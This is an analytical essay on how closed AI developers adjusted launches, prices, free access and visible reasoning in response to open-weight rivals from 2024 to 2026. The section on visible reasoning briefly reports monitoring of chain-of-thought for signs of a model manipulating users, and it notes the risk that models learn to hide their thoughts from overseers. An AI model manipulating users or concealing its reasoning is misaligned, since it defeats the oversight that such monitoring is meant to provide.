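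Two months later, Anthropic did much the same thing. It released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and then, a few weeks later on 22 September, Opus 5.5, which was much cheaper than Fable 5.1 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that the model matched Fable 5.1 on most work. In both cases Anthropic launched an expensive model and then a cheaper Opus model of similar quality. This looks like a regular product cycle, which would have produced Opus 5 at around that time even without K3. General pressure from open models may have sped up the cycle, but that is a different claim from saying that K3 moved one launch.

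The case that Gemini 3.6 Flash was a response to K3 is weaker still. Gemini 3.6 Flash, part of Google's line of fast, inexpensive models, competed mainly on speed. K3 was the slowest of the six models that Taboga compared, so customers who wanted a fast model had little reason to choose it. Google may still have adjusted the launch date because of K3, but the only evidence is the timing.

K3 probably didn't cause either launch. It may have brought Opus 5 forward by a few days, as competition from Gemini 3 probably did with GPT-5.2. A journalist reported GPT-5.2's originally planned launch date, but nobody has reported one for Opus 5.

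### Llama 3.1 and the summer of 2024

There seems to be no report that any closed developer moved a launch because of Llama 3.1, which Meta released on 23 July 2024. Two of the most prominent closed models of that summer were already out by then. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, and OpenAI released GPT-4o mini on 18 July. The five-day gap is not evidence that OpenAI hurried GPT-4o mini out to get ahead of Meta, though that is possible.

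OpenAI launched its next major model, o1, in September 2024. According to SiliconANGLE, Wired's sources said that OpenAI had sacrificed some "experimental rigor" for speed and had run o1 on software it hadn't designed for commercial use. SiliconANGLE doesn't mention a link to Llama 3.1, and OpenAI had less reason to hurry o1 because of Llama 3.1 than to hurry o3-mini because of R1. Llama 3.1 was a general-purpose model that competed with GPT-4o, while o1 was OpenAI's first reasoning model, and DeepSeek didn't release R1 until four months later.

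## Price cuts and cheaper new models

Closed developers seldom lower the price of a model already on sale, and R1 didn't change that, even though a price cut should be their quickest response to an open rival. They can change a price in an afternoon, but they can bring a launch forward only if the model is nearly ready. Price changes should also be the easiest response to find, because price lists are public, unlike launch schedules. Until the summer of 2026, AI got cheaper mainly because new models offered more for the money than old ones.

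### Four things people call a price cut

News reports use "price cut" for at least four different changes:

- a lower list price for the same model, so that existing customers pay less without doing anything
- a cheaper successor, where the old model keeps its price and customers save only if they switch
- a temporary price, which the developer offers at launch or for a fixed period
- a cancelled increase, where the developer has announced a higher price and then drops the plan

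When a developer cuts the price of an unchanged model, it has made a decision about price alone. A new model may be cheaper simply because it runs on fewer chips, so the effect of competition is hard to separate from that of engineering. A temporary low price may be an ordinary way to attract customers to a new product. Cancelling a planned price increase doesn't lower anyone's bill, but it is unusually good evidence because the developer has already published the price it intended to charge.

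Some coverage of Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 confused a cheaper new model with a price cut. Chinese financial news presented the launch as part of a price war. B360's *Chinese AI drives price competition among US labs* (2026), a report from Beijing, mentioned Opus 5 alongside an 80% price cut by OpenAI because Anthropic was offering nearly its best performance at half the price. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) did the same, so the confusion was not limited to Chinese coverage.

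"Half the price" compared Opus 5 with Claude Fable 5, a larger model that cost $10 / $50. Opus 5 cost $5 / $25, the same as its predecessor, Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*. It was therefore none of the four. Anthropic also had its own reason to offer a model cheaper than Fable 5. Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports complaints that Fable 5 used so many tokens that customers exhausted their budgets.

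What customers pay can also change while the list price stays the same. The Decoder notes that Opus 4.7 cost 30% to 40% more per task than Opus 4.6 at identical rates. In September 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 at Fable 5's list price but cut the price of repeated input from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens. This matters for coding agents, which resend the whole conversation at every step. Woolf (2026) estimates in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* that the change made the model 70% to 75% cheaper to use, because repeated input makes up 96% to 99% of usage in such work.

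That estimate is too high if the percentages refer to tokens rather than money. If 97% of tokens are repeated input, 2% are new input and 1% are output, a million tokens would have cost $1.67 on Fable 5 and $0.94 on Fable 5.1. The saving of 44% is still large, but the usual two-number list price doesn't show it.

### Summer 2024

Three price changes around the release of Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024 look at first like a response to Meta.

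OpenAI launched GPT-4o mini on 18 July at $0.15 / $0.60 per million input and output tokens. It replaced GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT and cost over 60% less than GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) gives the reason as making AI "as broadly accessible as possible" and compares the model with Gemini Flash and Claude Haiku, the small closed models from Google and Anthropic. GPT-4o mini came out before Llama 3.1, so at most OpenAI was anticipating Meta's model.

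On 6 August 2024, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o at $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The May version had cost $5 and $15, so the new prices were 50% lower for input and 33% lower for output. Customers had to switch to the new version to get the lower price, though people often describe the change as a cut to GPT-4o. OpenAI gave no reason for the lower price, which appears near the end of *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), a technical post about making a model's answers follow a fixed format.

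Google announced the third change, a price cut for its existing Gemini 1.5 Flash model, on 8 August. From 12 August, for prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, it charged $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens, cuts of 78% and 71%. Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick (2024), in *Gemini 1.5 Flash price drop with tuning rollout complete, and more*, say only that Google wanted to make a popular model "even more affordable".

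Google had been charging $0.35 for Flash input, more than twice the input price of GPT-4o mini. Three weeks after OpenAI launched that model, Google cut Flash's input and output prices to exactly half of GPT-4o mini's. Google was very probably responding to OpenAI. Willison (2024) saw it this way at the time, describing a "pricing war" over small, fast models and listing the then-current offers from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

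The August version of GPT-4o is more plausibly a response to Llama 3.1, a direct competitor released two weeks earlier. But only the timing supports this, and releases often fall within two weeks of each other by coincidence. Google's next big price cut, of more than 50% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, came two months after Llama 3.1. *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing* (Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick, 2024) announced it together with improved versions of both Gemini models.

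Prices had also been falling quickly for some time. OpenAI's prices per token fell by nearly 90% between March 2023 and November 2024, according to *Prices Tumble*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. That is about 75% a year, and 16 of the 20 months came before Llama 3.1. The article lists open models among the causes, along with competition between closed developers and cloud companies. Open models may well have kept general pressure on prices in these years, but that doesn't mean Llama 3.1 caused the August 2024 price cuts.

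### List prices hardly moved after R1

R1 was a much bigger price shock than Llama 3.1, so closed developers had more reason to respond to it. Zhang and colleagues' panel of models on OpenRouter makes it possible to check whether they did.

Zhang and colleagues wanted to use DeepSeek's releases as a natural experiment. If the releases had made some closed models cheaper, the effect on sales would show how much customers care about price. The models that cost the most compared with DeepSeek V3 should have faced the most pressure to cut prices, so the researchers looked for price changes related to that gap in the eight weeks from 20 January to 16 March 2025. They found a shift of only about 3% and concluded that posted prices "barely move". When they repeated the analysis for every eight-week window in the panel, the result for the window after R1 was near the middle of the range.

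Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than 80% of OpenRouter's paid revenue in early 2025, though it cost several times as much as R1. Anthropic never changed the model's price. In late February, Anthropic released a successor and rivals released comparable models. Within four weeks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had lost three quarters of its share.

*DeepSeek made it even harder for US AI companies*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, put the price of o3-mini at roughly double that of DeepSeek's R1 and took this as a sign that OpenAI recognised the threat. The price gap between o1-preview and R1 had been far wider. But o3-mini was a smaller model that OpenAI had planned before R1 came out, and nobody seems to have reported what OpenAI originally meant to charge. OpenAI may have lowered the price at the last minute, or it may have planned a cheap model all along.

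List prices also leave out the discounts that large customers negotiate. Holmes, in *Chatbots Get Cheaper; Anthropic Reigns Supreme in Coding*, reported signs later in 2025 that AI companies were softening their prices for businesses. He connected this with Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella's prediction that open models would bring prices down. If closed developers responded to R1 mainly through discounts rather than cuts to their public prices, OpenRouter's data would not show it.

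### How prices fall when price lists don't change

Zhang and colleagues calculated two price indexes for the period from 2024 to 2026, which give very different results.

The quality-adjusted index tracks the price of a given level of capability, whichever model provides it. The researchers estimated how a model's list price depends on its capability, its speed, how much text it can take in at once, whether it is a reasoning model and whether it is open. They then calculated the weekly price change for a model with fixed characteristics, giving more weight to heavily used models. The index fell by 71% a year, halving in less than seven months.

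The other index tracks the same models from week to week and excludes new models. It fell by 14% a year when every model counted equally, but rose by about 11% a year when models were weighted by use, because two very popular models became more expensive after launching at low prices. Google raised the price of Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2025, and DeepSeek raised the price of V4 Flash in August 2026.

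Both can be right. Suppose a model costs $10 all year, and in December a rival launches an equally good one for $3. The price of that quality has fallen by 70%, even though neither developer has changed the price of an existing model. If the first developer keeps charging $10, it loses customers.

Closed developers changed a model's list price in 4.8% of the months it was on sale, or about once every 21 months. A frontier model loses half its share of revenue in about 12 weeks, so most are out of date before their prices change. When prices of important models changed, they went up as often as down. At a rate of 4.8% a month, a closed model has only about a 9% chance of a price change in any two-month period, so stable prices after R1 were normal.

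A large cut to the price of a model already on sale is therefore unusual enough to need explaining, especially soon after its launch.

OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% in June 2025, from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 per million output tokens. This was less than two months after o3's release but nearly five months after the release of DeepSeek's R1. If R1 had been the main reason for the cut, OpenAI could have set the lower price when it launched o3 in April.

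In November 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 at $5 / $25, two thirds less than the $15 / $75 it had charged before. This was again a cheaper successor rather than a cut to an existing model's price, though The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two thirds* describes it as a price cut. The launch came a week after Google released Gemini 3 and less than two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5.1. Briefly's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 pricing cut signals a shift* says the new price was closer to those two companies' prices but still higher. Competition with them is enough to explain the lower price, without R1 or any other open model.

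### OpenAI considered large cuts before Kimi K3

In the spring of 2026, the list prices of the best closed models were rising. The current price list in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* has GPT-5.4 at $2.50 / $15 and GPT-5.5 at twice that, $5 / $30. Anthropic released Fable 5 in early June at $10 / $50. DeepSeek, by contrast, said on 23 May that it would make its 75% price cut on V4 Pro permanent, according to the Miami Herald.

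On 10 June the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was considering drastic price cuts to win customers from Anthropic. Christy (2026) summarised the article for Reuters in *OpenAI considers drastic price cuts, anticipating war for users with Anthropic*, adding that the discussions were still in flux. A day later Bloomberg, citing its own sources, reported in *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) that OpenAI expected Anthropic to lower its prices and was considering doing the same if Anthropic did.

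Both accounts concern Anthropic, but they differ on whether OpenAI meant to move before it or follow it. Moonshot put Kimi K3 on sale five weeks later, so K3 can't have prompted OpenAI's move.

Cheaper open models were already affecting customers' choices. Semafor's *AI price war begins* reported that Fable 5 cost roughly 50 times as much per token as DeepSeek V4, and that some businesses were saving up to 95% by using open models for most of their work. OODA Loop's *The AI price war is here piling pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic* described tools that automatically send routine steps to cheap models and only the difficult ones to ChatGPT or Claude. OpenAI was therefore competing with Anthropic for the difficult work and with DeepSeek for the rest.

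On 14 July, two days before K3 went on sale, Altman pointed out in a post that OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, was half the price of Fable 5, and said OpenAI would be "happy to deliver at one-quarter of the price" (Chang, 2026, *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war*). A quarter of Fable 5's price would have been $2.50 / $12.50. Ten weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol at $2 / $10.

### The price changes of July to September 2026

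GPT-5.6 came in three sizes, from Sol, the largest, to Terra and then Luna. OpenAI cut the prices of Luna and Terra on 30 July, three weeks after their general release, but left Sol's unchanged until late August. *GPT-5.6 API pricing changes*, a table on OpenAI's developer forum, gives the old and new prices of all three. The sources for most of the other changes in the table below are Woolf and *Kimi涨价、OpenAI降价* (2026), an account of the summer by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

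| Date | Model | Earlier or planned price | New price | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 | Same model, lower list price (−80%) |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 | Same model, lower list price (−20%) |
| 10 August | Claude Sonnet 5 | $3 / $15 planned from 1 September | Stays at $2 / $10 | Cancelled increase |
| 13 August | Gemini 3.7 Flash | $1.50 / $7.50 (previous version) | $0.75 / $3.75 until 1 January 2027 | Cheaper successor at a temporary price |
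| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20 until at least 21 November | Same model, temporary price |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $4 / $20 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | $2 / $10 | Cheaper successor |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 (GPT-5.6 Luna) | $0.10 / $0.50 | Cheaper successor |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $5 / $25 (Opus 5) | $4 / $20 | Cheaper successor |

Opus 5.5 saved customers more than its list price suggests, because Anthropic also cut the price of repeated input from $0.50 to $0.20. With the token mix assumed above for coding agents, a job would cost 43% less on Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* gives a similar figure, 40%.

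These changes were much larger than the usual decline. In March, OpenAI charged $2.50 / $15 for GPT-5.4. By the end of July, Luna matched its benchmark score at about a thirteenth of that price, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom*. That is a 92% fall in about four months, compared with about 34% at the usual rate of 71% a year. Luna may need more tokens than GPT-5.4 to reach that score, which would reduce the saving, but probably not enough to bring it near the usual decline.

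GPT-6 Sol cost 60% less for input and 67% less for output than GPT-5.6 Sol did at launch. Much of this cut reversed a recent increase, because OpenAI had doubled the price of its main model between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Compared with GPT-5.4, GPT-6 Sol was 20% cheaper for input and 33% cheaper for output.

Customers ended up paying less per token. Woolf cites data from Vercel, whose gateway passes requests to many models, showing that the average token cost 43% as much in October as in April. Total spending still rose because customers used far more tokens.

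### Did lower costs cause the cuts?

In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI says it made the July cuts because its models had become cheaper to run and it was passing on the gains to customers. It says Sol had rewritten some of the low-level code that runs the models, which helped reduce the cost of serving "the model", apparently Sol itself, by 20%. Sol's experiments had also made token generation over 15% more efficient. Willison (2026) quotes an engineering post in which OpenAI describes how Sol found calculations that the system could do in advance, do in parallel or skip.

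If these two gains were separate and both translated fully into lower costs, serving would cost 0.80 ÷ 1.15, or about 70%, of what it did before. That 30% saving would cover the price cut to Terra, but is far too small to cover the 80% cut to Luna. OpenAI also mentions other improvements, including better routing of requests, and may have made larger savings on Luna. But it would have had to make them within a few weeks of setting Luna's original price, or to have known about them when it set that price.

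OpenAI could also have afforded the cut without any new savings. The investor Gavin Baker, quoted in Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment*, has described a world where two or three dominant laboratories earn 90% margins on running their models. Nobody outside OpenAI knows Luna's real margin, but if it were 90%, OpenAI would have spent 10 cents to serve what it sold for a dollar, and a price of 20 cents would still be twice its costs.

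Costs alone also poorly explain how OpenAI priced Sol. On the day it reported clear savings for Sol, OpenAI did not lower the price but offered a faster service at twice the standard rate. It cut Sol's price three weeks later, but called the new rate promotional and guaranteed it for only three months, although savings from better software should last. Reuters' *OpenAI Cuts Developer Pricing For Frontier GPT-5.6 Sol Model* (2026) put the cut in the context of competition from Anthropic and Chinese models.

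Lower costs and competition can both help explain a price cut. When costs fall, a developer can lower its price or keep the savings as profit, and competition makes it harder to keep them. OpenAI's explanation is probably true, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI passed so much of the savings on to Luna's customers so soon after launch.

### DeepSeek was probably the target for Luna

Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* reported OpenAI's explanation but added pressure from cheap Chinese open-weight models and from competition with Anthropic. Woolf agrees that OpenAI and Anthropic were reacting to each other, but he doubts that this alone could produce an 80% cut and points to the many cheaper substitutes, including DeepSeek's. The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut* also mentions Microsoft, which was promoting its own closed models as cheaper alternatives to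 OpenAI's.

The prices are better evidence than these opinions. The table shows what a job with 10,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens would have cost on Luna and some of its rivals, assuming every model used the same number of tokens.

| Model | Weights | List price | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $2 / $6 | 3.2 cents |
| Google's Flash model before Gemini 3.7 | Closed | $1.50 / $7.50 | 3.0 cents |
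| GPT-5.6 Luna at launch | Closed | $1 / $6 | 2.2 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | $0.435 / $0.87 | 0.61 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Luna from 30 July | Closed | $0.20 / $1.20 | 0.44 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna | Closed | $0.10 / $0.50 | 0.20 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash at its April price | Open | $0.14 / $0.28 | 0.20 cents |

OpenAI needed an 80% cut to compete with DeepSeek, but not with these closed models, which already cost more than Luna when it launched. The cut took Luna from more than three and a half times V4 Pro's price to somewhat below it. In September, GPT-6 Luna almost exactly matched the original price of V4 Flash. Woolf notes that at Luna's old price, it would have lost to V4 Pro on OpenAI's chart of quality against cost per task.

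The Luna cut is the most convincing case of a closed developer lowering a list price because of open models, since it was sudden and brought the price roughly level with an open rival's. There is no such evidence for Llama 3.1 or R1. But OpenAI hasn't said that open models were the reason, and DeepSeek had already been selling V4 for two months when OpenAI announced Luna at $1 / $6, so something must have changed in July. OpenAI may have found its new savings, or seen that too few customers were choosing Luna over DeepSeek. Kimi K3 may also have made OpenAI more worried about Chinese competition in general, though K3 was far too expensive to compete with Luna.

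OpenAI's price changes also suggest pressure from open rivals. On 30 July it cut the price of its smallest model by 80% and its middle one by 20%, and left the largest unchanged. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) called Anthropic the clearest holdout because it kept its best models at premium prices. In September Anthropic kept Fable 5.1's list price at $10 / $50, and OpenAI charged the same for a new and larger model, GPT-6 Astra. List prices fell furthest where open models were good substitutes and didn't fall where there were none. However, customers with large volumes of simple work also tend to care more about price, which would produce a similar pattern even without open rivals.

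### Sonnet 5, Sol and Opus 5.5

Anthropic's decision not to raise the price of Claude Sonnet 5 is the price decision most likely to have been a response to Kimi K3 in particular. Anthropic had planned to charge $3 / $15 from 1 September, the same as Moonshot charged for K3, an open model that was probably better than Sonnet 5. K3 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, from Anthropic's more expensive line. Anthropic cancelled the increase 25 days after K3 went on sale. 虎嗅网 reports that Anthropic's stated aim was to give companies building on Sonnet 5 stable, predictable costs.

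Anthropic might have cancelled Sonnet 5's price increase because of either the open-weight model or OpenAI's closed model, Terra. OpenAI had cut Terra's price to $2 / $12 eleven days before Anthropic's decision, so a more expensive Sonnet 5 would also have compared badly with Terra. There is no proof that Anthropic would have kept the increase if the open-weight model had not existed.

Rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic explains the changes to Sol and Opus better than competition from open models does. It fits the reports from June, Altman's choice of Fable 5 as the price to beat, and the shift in customers' spending. 凤凰网科技's *AI价格战升温* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal article from October, cites OpenRouter's analysis of about 120,000 businesses that used the two companies' tools. Anthropic's share of what these businesses spent on the two companies fell from three quarters at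 the start of the year to roughly half by September. One startup's chief executive told the Journal that his company was moving from Anthropic to OpenAI to save money and to depend less on any single developer. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares.

The same article says that businesses were increasingly using cheap Chinese open models for some tasks, so open models were still competing with closed ones. But they had stopped getting cheaper. Moonshot had set K3's price far above its predecessor's, and on 11 August DeepSeek warned that it would soon raise its prices substantially. OpenAI cut Sol's price ten days later, and both American companies launched cheaper models in September. If they had been following open rivals' prices, they would have had less reason to cut their own in August and September than in June.

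OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 within hours of each other on 22 September (Nolan, 2026, *What AI slowdown?*), so the most either could have done in response to the other was adjust its price at the last moment. Anthropic explained its lower price by saying that Opus 5.5 "requires less compute to serve than Opus 5" (quoted by Woolf). This is more persuasive than OpenAI's explanation for Luna, because Opus 5.5 was a new model and the 20% reduction in its list price was modest.

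By the autumn, closed developers' prices may have been influencing those of open models. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October, three and a half weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol. It charged a third less than it had for K3, exactly matching OpenAI's price.

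## Free access and visible reasoning

A lower list price helps businesses and programmers who pay by the token, but most ChatGPT users don't pay. To keep them, OpenAI has to improve its free tier, which usually has usage limits.

When DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, it also offered the model in a free app. OpenAI offered its reasoning models only to subscribers paying at least $20 a month. Many people therefore first used a reasoning model in DeepSeek's app, and a cheaper OpenAI API would not have brought them back.

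Free access also spreads a capability much faster than a price cut does. When a developer moves a feature from the paid tier to the free one, everyone with an account can try it within days. The developer earns nothing directly from free use, so it needs either a model that is cheap to run or another source of money.

### o3-mini for free users

On 23 January 2025, three days after R1 came out, Altman wrote, "Big news: the free tier of ChatGPT is going to get o3-mini!" (quoted in TechRadar's *ChatGPT o3-mini will be free for all*, 2025). OpenAI had announced o3-mini before R1's release, but had apparently not said that free users would get it. R1 could therefore explain why OpenAI gave o3-mini to free users, though not why it launched the model. Futurism's *For Altman's Eyes Only* reported as fact that OpenAI had made the model free in response to DeepSeek's free app.

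R1 may not have prompted the offer of free access. OpenAI may have decided on it weeks earlier and held the announcement until January. Altman also made the promise before R1 had alarmed investors, though OpenAI's researchers would have noticed straight away a model that performed nearly as well as o1. And o3-mini was cheap enough to give away, with a list price of $4.40 per million output tokens, less than a tenth of o1's.

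But OpenAI had kept o1-mini, its previous small reasoning model, for paying customers. TechRadar's reporter, who had wondered in December how long free users would have to wait for o3-mini, called the news a "nice surprise". R1 probably had some influence on the decision, but nobody has reported what OpenAI planned for free users before R1 came out.

OpenAI (2025) told free users to select "Reason" when writing a message, but didn't give a usage limit. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to the DeepSeek buzz* (2025) guessed that free users would get a handful of queries an hour.

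Altman made a bigger promise on 12 February, when he said free users would get unlimited access to GPT-5 and subscribers would get a "higher level of intelligence". CNN (2025) reported the promise in the context of DeepSeek's rise. When a Reddit user asked on 31 January whether DeepSeek had changed his plans, Altman had already said that OpenAI would "maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). A smaller lead makes it riskier to keep good models behind a paywall, but Altman didn't draw that connection himself.

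### What R1 showed and o1 hid

R1 showed users its full reasoning, known as a chain of thought, including mistakes and false starts, whereas o1 showed them only a summary written by a model.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives several reasons for hiding the full text of a model's reasoning. OpenAI wanted to be able to check the text for signs that the model was manipulating users. This required not training the model to make its reasoning presentable, and the unpolished text might contain things that users shouldn't see. OpenAI also mentioned user experience and "competitive advantage". Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies to train their models on this reasoning.

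Training one model on another's output is called distillation. A rival sends the model thousands of hard problems, saves its working and answers, and trains a smaller model to produce the same text. The working is especially valuable because it contains every step, whereas the answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, which teaches a model little about solving the next problem. DeepSeek had already published R1's weights, so it had much less to protect by hiding the model's working.

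o1 was harder to use because OpenAI hid its reasoning. TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared both models on messy web data and found o1 slightly more accurate but R1 better for practical work. In one failed test, R1's visible reasoning showed that the fault lay in the software that fetched the data, not in the model. o1 gave only a wrong answer and a vague outline of its reasoning.

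In the same Reddit session, Altman said OpenAI would soon show a more detailed version of its models' reasoning, and he credited R1 with changing the company's mind. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, warned that "showing all chain of thought leads to competitive distillation", but he said expert users wanted to see it and OpenAI would look for a balance (Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*).

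About a week later, OpenAI began showing both free and paying users of o3-mini a fuller summary of the model's reasoning, but not the raw text. An OpenAI representative told Jackson that the raw text was hard to understand. An extra processing step simplifies it, removes unsafe content and translates it into the user's language.

The fuller summary restored much of what users had been missing. TechTalks' reviewer gave o3-mini a messy file of share prices and asked what a monthly investment of $140 in seven technology companies would be worth. The summary showed how the model had picked out the right companies and divided the money among them.

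OpenAI's change of policy on visible reasoning is better evidence of a response to R1 than the free access to o3-mini. OpenAI had hidden the reasoning since September 2024 and changed its policy less than three weeks after R1's release. Its chief executive named R1 as the reason. The concession was limited, because rivals still couldn't copy the full reasoning.

### Google and Anthropic

Google had a reasoning model before DeepSeek released R1. *Gemini Thinks Faster*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, dates Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to December 2024, and programmers could use the January version free through Google's API. In February, Google added the model to its Gemini app for free and let users see its thought process. Google's *Access the latest 2.0 experimental models in the Gemini app* doesn't mention DeepSeek or any other open rival. R1 may have hurried the move into the app, but the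 timing is the only evidence for this.

In March, Google opened its own research tool, also called Deep Research, to all Gemini accounts, with lower limits for people who didn't pay, according to 9to5Google (2025). On 25 March it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its best model, to subscribers, and four days later to everyone. Android Central's *Google is gifting its best AI model yet, Gemini 2.5 Pro* quotes Google as wanting to get the model "into more people's hands asap". Google's competition with ChatGPT for the same users is enough to explain its hurry.

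In about May 2025, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro's full reasoning with summaries. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, product manager Logan Kilpatrick explained that very few users of the Gemini app read the full reasoning. He accepted that programmers needed it and said Google could explore bringing it back in AI Studio, its website for developers.

Programmers complained that they could no longer tell why the model had failed, and VentureBeat suggested that open models such as R1 would benefit. It also quoted Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, who pointed out that hiding the reasoning makes distillation much harder. Kambhampati doubts that this text reliably shows how a model reaches its answer, so users may have lost less than they thought. Competition from open models with visible reasoning didn't stop Google from hiding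 its own model's reasoning four months after R1's release.

Anthropic released its first model with a reasoning mode, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 24 February 2025. Free users got the model but not the reasoning mode, called extended thinking, which was available everywhere except the free tier, according to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*. Techzine thought this made sense because reasoning is expensive to run. Anthropic also earned much of its money from programmers and businesses, so it had less reason than OpenAI to compete for users who didn't pay.

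Subscribers, however, could read Claude's reasoning in raw form, apart from rare passages that Anthropic hid because they might be harmful. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) says that this would help users check answers and help researchers detect deception. It also lists the risks that the text might not show what led to an answer, that people might use it to get around the safeguards, and that future models might learn to hide some of their thoughts. Anthropic called the feature a "research preview". Its choice resembled DeepSeek's, but it didn't mention DeepSeek, and its stated reasons were safety research and trust.

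### Baidu stops charging for Ernie

The Chinese search company Baidu changed its policy more than any of the American developers. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had long argued that closed models were the only viable path, according to The Standard's *Chinas Baidu to make latest Ernie AI model open source*. Since 2023, Baidu had charged up to 59.9 yuan ($8.20) a month for the premium features of its chatbot, Ernie Bot. On 13 February 2025 it announced that the whole service would be free from 1 April. The next day it promised to publish the next Ernie model.

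Baidu then made the service free on 16 March, the day it launched Ernie X1, a reasoning model similar to R1. Fortune's *Baidu releases reasoning AI model to take on DeepSeek* (2025), a Bloomberg report, notes that this was earlier than planned. Baidu had published the original date, so outsiders can be certain that it made the change 16 days early.

Baidu said that lower running costs had made free access possible (Lim, 2025, *Baidu shares pop after it makes ERNIE Bot, its flagship AI product*). That week, Li said that these costs could fall by more than 90% a year, according to Yicai Global's *Baidu to Turn AI Model Ernie Bot Free-of-Charge From April 1*. Falling costs may explain why Baidu could drop the fee, but not why it moved the date, because even at 90% a year, costs fall by only about 10% in 16 days. The simplest explanation for the new date is that Baidu wanted as many people as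 possible to try X1 at launch.

Caixin Global's *DeepSeek's Meteoric Rise Forces Baidu to Drop Chatbot Paywalls* (2025) attributes the original decision to make Ernie Bot free to DeepSeek. Ernie Bot was already losing ground to other chatbots, including ByteDance's Doubao, so Baidu had reason to drop the fee anyway. But Baidu also added R1 to its search engine and abandoned its opposition to open models within weeks of R1's release. DeepSeek was probably the main reason for free access too, since few people would pay for Ernie when a better-known reasoning model was free.

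### Free ChatGPT in 2026

OpenAI still limited free text chats a year after it released GPT-5. On 6 August 2026 it announced that it would remove this limit but keep limits on images, voice and some other features (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send*). Free users also got a "Think" button for more careful answers. Gizchina's *OpenAI Is Removing ChatGPT's Text Limits Next Week* (2026) called the change a real shift, because the text limits had been the main difference between free and paid accounts.

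Since October, the main difference between free and paid access in ordinary chat has been the quality of the model. Free users get GPT-6 Luna and most subscribers get the larger GPT-6 Sol, according to News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026). This is close to what Altman described in February 2025. ChatGPT now has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to 凤凰网's *GPT-6免费开放，重置额度+1* (2026).

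Small models have become cheap enough for this. Suppose a free user sends 20 messages a week, each using 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. The table shows what a year of those messages would cost at Luna's list prices.

| Model and price | List price | One user for a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna at launch | $1 / $6 | $4.16 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna from 30 July 2026 | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.83 |
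| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.36 |

For 1.2 billion people, that is a fall from about $5 billion to about $440 million a year. OpenAI's costs are presumably lower than its list prices, and the number of messages is an assumption.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have linked either change to open rivals. It announced unlimited texts three weeks after Kimi K3 went on sale, but also a week after it cut Luna's price by 80%. Cheaper small models could explain both decisions. OpenAI also had other reasons to want more free users, since it was preparing to sell shares and had been working on advertising, which would earn money from people who don't subscribe.

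Giving a new model to free users also exposes far more people to its faults. News Wire reports that GPT-6 did worse than earlier models on some of the teen safety tests in OpenAI's system card. OpenAI still released it to free users about two weeks after the first paying customers got it.

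## Open-weight models released by closed developers

A closed developer can also compete with open-weight rivals by publishing an open-weight model itself. Such a model is a counter-release only if, without those rivals, the developer would have kept the weights private, published them later or set stricter terms.

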